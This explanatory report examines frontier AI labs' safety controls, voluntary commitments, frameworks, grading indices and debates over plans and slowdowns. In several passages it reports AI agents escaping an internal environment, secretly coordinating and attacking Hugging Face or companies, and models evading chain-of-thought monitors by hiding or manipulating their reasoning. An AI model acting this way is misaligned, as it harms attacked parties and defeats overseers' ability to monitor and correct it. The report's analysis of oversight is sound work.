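# Do frontier AI laboratories have adequate controls, and how do they respond to demands for oversight?

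## What are frontier laboratories being asked to control, and by whom?

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The leaders are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their competitors include Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

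The people who run the leading AI companies say openly that their products could become dangerous. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even if an AI system pursued exactly the aims its makers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collected that warning along with appeals for limits from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the same day. Critics reply that the warnings come without a plan, and that laboratories asked how they will keep control usually ask for more time and money. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the companies are supposed to control, who wants them to control it, and what would count as enough control.

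### Misuse, theft and misalignment

The most familiar danger is misuse, where someone uses a working model to harm other people, for example by getting its help with a weapon or a break-in. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a periodic grading of AI companies by outside experts, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. The index also reports that Mythos wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run.

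Theft is a concern because anyone who copies a model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. Mistral publishes its weights, so theft is hardly a concern there, though what strangers do with the model is a serious one.

Laboratories are also asked to control misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Until recently, this worry was fairly theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand, and that Anthropic's agents had also hacked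 into companies from inside an internal environment. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered any of these incidents.

### Three kinds of control

A control mechanism is anything that can prevent, detect or stop dangerous behaviour or use of an AI system. The term covers three different things.

Technical measures include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring what an agent does with software, and restricting access to its weights. Written rules determine when those measures must be in place. The main ones are the companies' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The level of ability that triggers extra safeguards is called a capability threshold. The authority to stop work may belong to a chief executive,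 a safety committee, a board or, more recently, a government official.

Suppose tests show that a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. A filter that blocks such requests is useful, but the next model may not have one unless a rule requires it. Someone also has to apply the rule by reading the test results, deciding that the model has crossed the threshold, and holding back its release even while a competitor releases its own.

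Any one of these can be sound while another is ineffective. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had written thresholds but no procedure for deciding about deployment if one was breached, and that OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on risk. One reviewer also criticized the reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention". That is true, but a person with authority to stop a model can hardly use that authority without detection.

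### From the 2023 pledges to December 2026

In July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight voluntary commitments, and AGORA's copy of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains the full text. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts; to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders; and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. They also promised to share information on risks, take reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders, label AI-generated content, study harms to society and apply AI to large social problems. The list did not include a level of danger at which a company would stop, an inspector or a penalty.

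At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain later that year, four major developers made a similar pledge, agreeing to open their models to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went considerably further, and much of what followed originated in them. Sixteen companies signed at the outset, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe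 risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they were chosen, and state what the company would do on reaching one. "In the extreme", signatories would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

Governments promised less than the companies did. The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, welcomed the companies' pledges but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

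For two years, little happened to make oversight urgent. Then, in June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, and the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then opened it to the public on 9 July. The Hugging Face attack also happened in July. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for oversight, and on 29 September the leading laboratories signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

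### Who wants oversight, and what they ask for

Congress had three serious bills before it by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The sponsors disagree about whether government staff or independent organisations should do the testing, and whether a company should need approval before each release. The executive branch wants AI companies to be audited. Six companies that signed the accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

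Employees' demands have grown since 2024. In June of that year, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that listed risks up to the loss of control of autonomous systems. They asked for transparency and whistleblower protection, arguing that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). On 28 July 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere had asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary. They said this would let safety and security measures catch up, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

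In polls, most Americans support government oversight of AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In June, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported 89% support for making companies publish safety-test results, 89% for independent review before deployment and 80% for a federal power to block a risky system. It is easier to get such broad support when the questions mention no drawbacks. Still, only 16% would give the companies the final say in a safety dispute with the government, while 49% would give it to the government and 35% were unsure.

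The companies' leaders now ask for many of the same things. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government authority to block training or release. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. Some of the public shares his suspicion. Verasight found that 43% thought the industry's own proposals mainly served the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protected the public. Sacks's objection is much stronger against rules that reach small developers than against rules confined to the few companies that train the largest models.

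### Six tests of adequacy

These demands keep returning to a handful of properties that a control mechanism either has or lacks. Six questions pick them out.

1. Is the trigger measurable? A company that promises to act on "serious" risk can decide afterwards what was serious. If it names a test and a score, it has much less room. The Seoul signatories accepted this in principle, agreeing that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A number can still mislead, of course, and models have already outgrown some of the tests that researchers built for dangerous abilities.

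2. Does the rule cover internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work, often before the public can use it? OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how the two were related.

3. Can someone who does not profit from a release stop it? A chief executive with a large shareholding may choose caution, and Amodei recently delayed both releases and the training of Anthropic's next model. But that was his choice to make. At Google DeepMind, reviewers could not tell which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

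4. Can outsiders verify compliance? This takes access, freedom to publish, and some independence from the company that pays. Reviewers found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

5. Does a breach have consequences? Mistral and Z.ai both signed up at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, which took place in February 2025. Neither had one in June 2026, by the Future of Life Institute's account, and the Seoul text provides no penalty.

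6. Can the company rewrite the rule alone? Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, their promises to halt training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. Companies do need to revise rules in a field that changes this fast. What matters is whether anybody else has a say in the revision.

A purely voluntary arrangement will struggle with the last two, whatever it contains, because the company can withdraw unless a contract or its own charter binds it. A laboratory could also pass all six while running a filter that a determined amateur can bypass, so whether the technical measures work needs separate evidence.

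### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers many of these topics and is useful for comparing companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies based on a public leaderboard of models, continued investment in frontier systems, and region. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

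Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance, then gave letter grades against absolute standards. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Previous edition |
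|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

The scores are more informative than the letter grades, which round down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, though one sentence in the Index gives it a C+. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is real. No company got above a D+ in existential safety.

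The institute acknowledges that it cannot check the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Since companies choose what to disclose, a low grade may reflect bad practice or only a lack of disclosure. The institute could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, so the grades largely exclude the risk of theft. It also concedes that benchmarks understate real-world harm, that safety culture is hard to observe from documents, and that the reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

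The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning organisation, with the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's approach penalises developers who publish their weights and leave safety controls to the customer. Some of the indicators look like a campaigner's choices. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey. Both are in the same domain, which has ten indicators, so they probably change the total scores only a little. The reviewers' views seem more likely to have lowered every company's marks than to have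 changed the ranking, and they do not affect plain facts such as whether a company has published a framework.

The more practical problem is that the reviewers received their evidence before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, before the White House accord, and before Anthropic delayed its next training run.

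## Do laboratories answer safety questions by asking for more time and money?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, spent almost a decade looking for ways to control an AI more intelligent than its makers before concluding that nobody could. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that people outside the field seem to have more common sense about this than experts, who tend to reply that they can work it out with "more grant money and more time and a smarter team."

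That is close to the usual wording of the criticism, though Yampolskiy was talking about experts in general, and the mention of grants suggests academics more than companies. In April the hosts of another podcast, Triggernometry (2026), had asked him how OpenAI's Sam Altman would reply to him. Imitating Altman, he said, "We'll figure it out. We have AI helping us do research now." This is nearer to what the laboratories say, because they talk less about money than about using AI to solve the problem that AI creates.

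### The argument and the people who make it

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. The companies say that systems far more capable than today's could escape human control.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control such systems.
3. When someone asks the companies how they will do it, they describe research that needs more years and more computing power.
4. They go on building more capable systems in the meantime.

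If all four hold, the companies are exposing the public to a growing danger while relying on a solution that may not arrive in time.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how they would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as capable as a person across most intellectual work. "None had a plan," its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said in December 2025. Davies reported the remark in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, along with a demand from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for proof that companies can cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. Russell wrote that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. OpenAI and Google DeepMind replied to Davies by listing what they do now, such as testing models with independent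 experts and publishing safety frameworks, although Russell was asking about systems that do not exist yet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares examine the companies' ideas one at a time in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Elon Musk wanted xAI to build an AI that seeks the truth. They object that developers cannot reliably instil any chosen value, and that an AI devoted to truth above all else would have no particular use for people. They also warn readers not to assume that the companies have better plans in private, pointing out that banks employ security experts and many still require the short, gibberish passwords that the person who wrote the original US guidance apologised for in 2017. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, they add that the right plans are probably ones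 that AI company heads would loudly oppose.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar complaint on 3 October 2026, four days after the White House accord. He said that "alarmism without solutions" was not leadership and that the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility. When his interviewer raised executives' calls for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, noted that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called in September for a slowdown.

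Requests for more research have earned their bad reputation. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* recalls that American cigarette companies made "More research is needed" a corporate mantra in the 1950s, and contrasts them with AI executives, who advertise the worst danger themselves. The contrast is fair, because tobacco executives wanted more research into whether cigarettes did harm, while the laboratories concede the danger and want more research into preventing it. Their request is more honest, but they also have less excuse for continuing to develop AI before that research is done.

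Yampolskiy goes further than the other critics. He told Triggernometry that control is "not a question of more money or more time", because it resembles building a perpetual motion machine. The system would have to avoid every serious mistake forever, however much it improved itself and whoever attacked it. He also says he has shown that several of the tools needed for control are impossible. He thinks even a long pause would only postpone the disaster, so he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, while keeping narrow tools such as those that predict how proteins fold. His argument relies heavily on the analogy, but a well-tested physical law rules out perpetual motion, and nobody has a comparable law about intelligence.

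The conclusion also depends on demanding perfection. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* reports that Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, rejected that standard when asked about it. He said that nothing in the real world is "perfect", only "good enough" or "not good enough", and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. Leike was right about perfection, but people outside the company would find it hard to apply a bar that moves with the technology. Russell's figure has the advantage that a company could fail to meet it.

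### Superalignment, 2023–2024

General complaints about missing plans are hard to settle, but OpenAI's Superalignment project is much easier to judge because the company set a deadline and said how much it would commit.

In July 2023 OpenAI stated in *Introducing Superalignment* that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than all humans combined. Critics still quote the passage, as MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, does in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems, and said it would devote to them "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips on which companies train and run models.

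The method was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good as a human at safety research, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI first had to make that researcher trustworthy, and it listed three kinds of work:

- training it on tasks that people find hard to judge, by having other AI systems help with the judging;
- searching automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's inner workings;
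- deliberately training misaligned models to see whether these techniques caught them.

OpenAI set a respectable standard for success in a footnote, saying it would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced the machine learning and safety community.

The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work, who all said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had already posted under his own name that his team was "sailing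 against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute".

How far OpenAI fell short depends on the pledge's schedule, which it never defined. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Spread evenly over 48 months, 20% comes to about 4% in the first ten months. In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. If both percentages refer to the same stock of chips, the team got less than half of an even share. A schedule that left the bulk for the fourth year would technically allow this, but OpenAI closed the team long before then.

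Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the pledge would have been less generous than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total compute would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips.

The criticism that laboratories answer safety questions by asking for more time and money only partly fits Superalignment. OpenAI asked the public to wait four years, but it offered its own compute and did not ask for anyone else's. Its safety researchers then asked for more resources, and management refused. The sounder criticism is that a company can announce a safety budget, fail to provide it and face no consequence beyond bad press.

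OpenAI merged the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the merger, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Some of OpenAI's current work fits that description. Its alignment research blog page, *Research and Releases*, features LASER, a tool that picks out the data most worth examining when the company evaluates a model's safety.

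In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher. It now aims for an automated AI researcher that will work on alignment among other things, and in September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". A general AI researcher can also make models more capable, so how much it helps with control depends on what the company assigns it to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the approach fails because an AI able to solve alignment would already be able to deceive its makers, and people who cannot solve the problem themselves would struggle to tell a correct solution from a subtly wrong one. Supporters reply that researchers only need to align the next model, which can then help align its successor. This is more manageable, but an error that the first model's overseers miss could carry over to later models. The supporters' case therefore depends on people being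 able to check AI-written safety research, which was one of the problems Superalignment set out to solve.

The 2023 pledge included a number. OpenAI told Davies in December 2025 that it invests "heavily" in frontier safety research, and its chief scientist used the same word in September 2026. Neither gave a sum, a headcount or a share of compute, so these statements are not enough to compare the present effort with the pledge.

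### The plans that laboratories publish now

For the previous edition of its AI Safety Index, in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute collected what each company had published about controlling AGI. It found "no explicit strategy" for ensuring control or alignment at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it also listed a good deal of material that all three had published.

Google DeepMind has the most systematic document, a technical report from April 2025 that covers misuse and misalignment in detail for AI roughly as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults. Against misalignment, it proposes training the model to behave well and surrounding it with security measures in case the training fails. Before deploying a model, the company would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the model is safe enough. A safety case can be based on evidence that the model lacks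 the ability to do serious harm, or that the surrounding controls would catch it if it tried. The first kind stops being valid as models improve, so safety cases for very capable systems would depend almost entirely on the controls.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from 2023, is more of a research portfolio. It describes an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic future, depending on how hard alignment proves, and spreads the company's research over six areas. In 2025 Amodei added a target for one of them, interpretability. He wanted tools that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The same year Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, proposed "bumpers", meaning continuous testing with overlapping safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. OpenAI's equivalent is a set of principles, including defence in depth (several layers of protection), methods that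 scale with capability, and human control.

Tegmark's claim that "none had a plan" is too strong for these documents. DeepMind's report in particular is a plan by any ordinary standard. He is right if a plan must show in advance that control will hold. None of the eight companies in that edition had published a numerical limit on the chance that control or alignment would fail. There was little to assess outside the leading three. Z.ai said it was still developing a strategy, and the institute found no policy on existential risk at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

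Some of the laboratories' own staff say much the same. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also reported his personal estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. That is about 1% a year, or roughly a million times Russell's limit. The comparison is loose, because Hubinger's figure is a guess about AI from any source and Russell's is a standard for engineers, but the gap is too large for these differences to close.

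By the end of 2026, the argument had moved on to what success would look like. Critics accuse laboratories of "handoverism", a plan to let trustworthy AIs take charge. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei and Leike, who now works at Anthropic, both reject it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, proposes instead that people stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI, with well-aligned systems keeping ahead of misaligned ones. Barak concedes that this fails on the current path because it needs a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that "The Plan is No Plan", though the only better plan he knows of is not building superintelligence.

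### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's fullest recent statement is *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026 by Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling (training models with ever more compute) responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

He explains why by describing the weaknesses of the two main ways laboratories align a model. The first method is to reward the model for following a written specification, usually with another AI as judge. This works well on average, but it depends on the model applying what it learned to situations that training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules. The second method is to train the model on examples that encourage good character. Intensive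 training to achieve difficult goals may then teach the model to reason its way around that character while still sounding well-meaning.

Since neither method is reliable, Pachocki argues that checking the result matters even more than the training. OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI tries to base rewards only on the outcome, not on those steps. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its written reasoning, where a monitor can look for it.

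Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. The most serious problem seems to be that newer models can do much more without writing down their steps, which leaves a monitor nothing to read. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that examine the network's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

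His essay also contains the companies' best reply to the time-and-money criticism. He writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and that researchers are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Advances so far have come from work at the frontier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, was key to training the early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring only became possible once reasoning models existed. He adds that the world will need strong, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, and he considers this the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

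The history supports Pachocki up to a point, since a researcher in 2020 could not have studied models' written reasoning when models did not yet produce any. However, OpenAI has an obvious interest in believing that safety requires the models it sells, and Pachocki himself says that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

### The Index's grades for existential safety

In the Future of Life Institute's current AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind got a D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. According to the Index's summary, no company exceeds a C-. This is true, but it suggests that at least one company got a C-, and none did in the table of grades. The table is probably right, because it appears twice with the same grades.

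Reviewers marked the top three laboratories above the rest for their technical research and their support for outside researchers, but found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three. One reviewer called Anthropic's approach "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The reviewers' objections to the main research programmes vary in quality. One reviewer noted that interpretability tools aim to catch "most" problems, and that studying a model's internals ignores the circumstances in which people use it. Both points apply to Amodei's 2027 target. Another argued that alignment may be working too well in some of the worst cases so far, where a chatbot flatters a disturbed user or a model obeys a criminal. This argument equates alignment with obedience, but Pachocki uses the term more broadly. He wants models that act with honesty and care for people even when their instructions are unclear.

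The harshest remark about chain-of-thought monitoring came from a reviewer, who said that companies add the reasoning afterwards through fine-tuning and present it as the model's real thinking. OpenAI says it deliberately avoids training the reasoning to look good, which does not match that claim. Pachocki gives better reasons for doubting the method than the reviewer does.

### Time to research and time gained by slowing down

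The companies concede the first two premises of the argument. The third is accurate about time and compute but weak on money, since OpenAI promised a share of its own resources in 2023. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the fourth. A company gains time for research if it slows down, but not if it asks for four years and keeps scaling, because the danger approaches over the same period.

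Pachocki's reply does not necessarily cancel the benefit of slowing down, even if safety research depends on frontier models and would slow too. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous systems are four model generations away. Each new generation teaches safety researchers three units of what they need to know, and each year spent studying existing models teaches them one.

| Pace | Years until danger | Generations studied | Units learned |
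|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds one generation a year | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Everyone builds one every two years | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| One company slows to that pace and its rivals do not | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Slowing down together helps even though most of what researchers learn comes from new models. It would be useless only if they learned nothing from the models they already had, and OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that "we can use today's models to study many of these problems". The companies' real difficulty is the case in the last row, where one laboratory slows alone. If it learns nothing from its rivals' models and they do not follow its example, it loses some of its research without delaying the danger.

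Many of the people most worried about AI are also asking for time. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems. Also in July, 1,134 AI employees appealed to the US government, but Fortune (2026) noted that their statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

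Pachocki wants to automate AI research and point it at alignment. He also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards that auditors or governments could enforce. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to, but also that it directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Those two commitments will conflict if safety research falls behind, and Pachocki does not specify in his essay how far behind it would have to fall before OpenAI stopped.

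The companies also cannot count on Washington to arrange a joint slowdown. Less than a month before Bessent told executives to slow down, he had said "We can't pause", because China would not. The Future of Life Institute found that statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive in favour of a possible pause also depended on well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

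## What do the published safety frameworks commit laboratories to?

The leading laboratories have written a good deal about steps short of a pause, mostly in their safety frameworks, but they have not defined what would make them pause. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December of that year. By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

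### From a named danger to a decision

The frameworks follow roughly the same steps. A company names a danger and the level of model ability at which the danger would become serious. It tests its models for that ability, adds safeguards to any model that reaches the level, and decides whether to proceed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through all these steps with a model called Astra.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for the danger of cyberattack, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

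In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and tightened its controls before it finished testing. Astra then got a perfect score on a public benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built another benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, while working on these, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

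OpenAI's experts also set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Given this mixed evidence, OpenAI took the cautious view and classified Astra as Critical.

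OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all internal use in which the model had access to tools, and introduced alignment tests that it had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. For customers, the company trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and limited the most advanced abilities to selected testers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these measures, and the company's leadership then judged them sufficient. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

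Nobody could have worked out the result from test scores alone, because OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" systems without saying how many. Its standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

### The three leading frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. OpenAI's framework is in its second version, from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, the company promised to revise the framework, but it still used the existing thresholds when it released Astra. The entries for Google DeepMind below describe the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

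| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Threshold wording (weapons) | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them | "Meaningful assistance" to novices in creating known threats | Enough help to people with modest resources to add severe expected harm |
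| Timing of tests | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Before release; during development if a model may be Critical | Early-warning tests, set to raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold |
| Required safeguards | Present protections or better against weapons; further plans for other thresholds | High: enough to minimise severe harm before release. Critical: the same during development | A security level for each threshold; a safety case before release |
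| Internal deployment | In risk reports, if a model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones | Critical models, and major agents that only staff use | A safety case before large-scale use of models that can automate research |
| Power to amend | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google alone |

Anthropic's framework sets no threshold for cyberattack capabilities, although the company's Mythos system is able to hack. Anthropic says that its usage policy and other work address dangers outside the framework. Those measures may deal with hacking well, but the ability that led OpenAI to apply its strictest controls to Astra would not, by itself, trigger anything under Anthropic's framework.

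OpenAI's list leaves out manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) covers both in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so readers need both documents to know what it has promised about loss of control.

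Internal deployment is harder to compare because the companies promise different things about it. Anthropic mainly promises to report. Once it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can keep using the model in the meantime. Its risk reports must also cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

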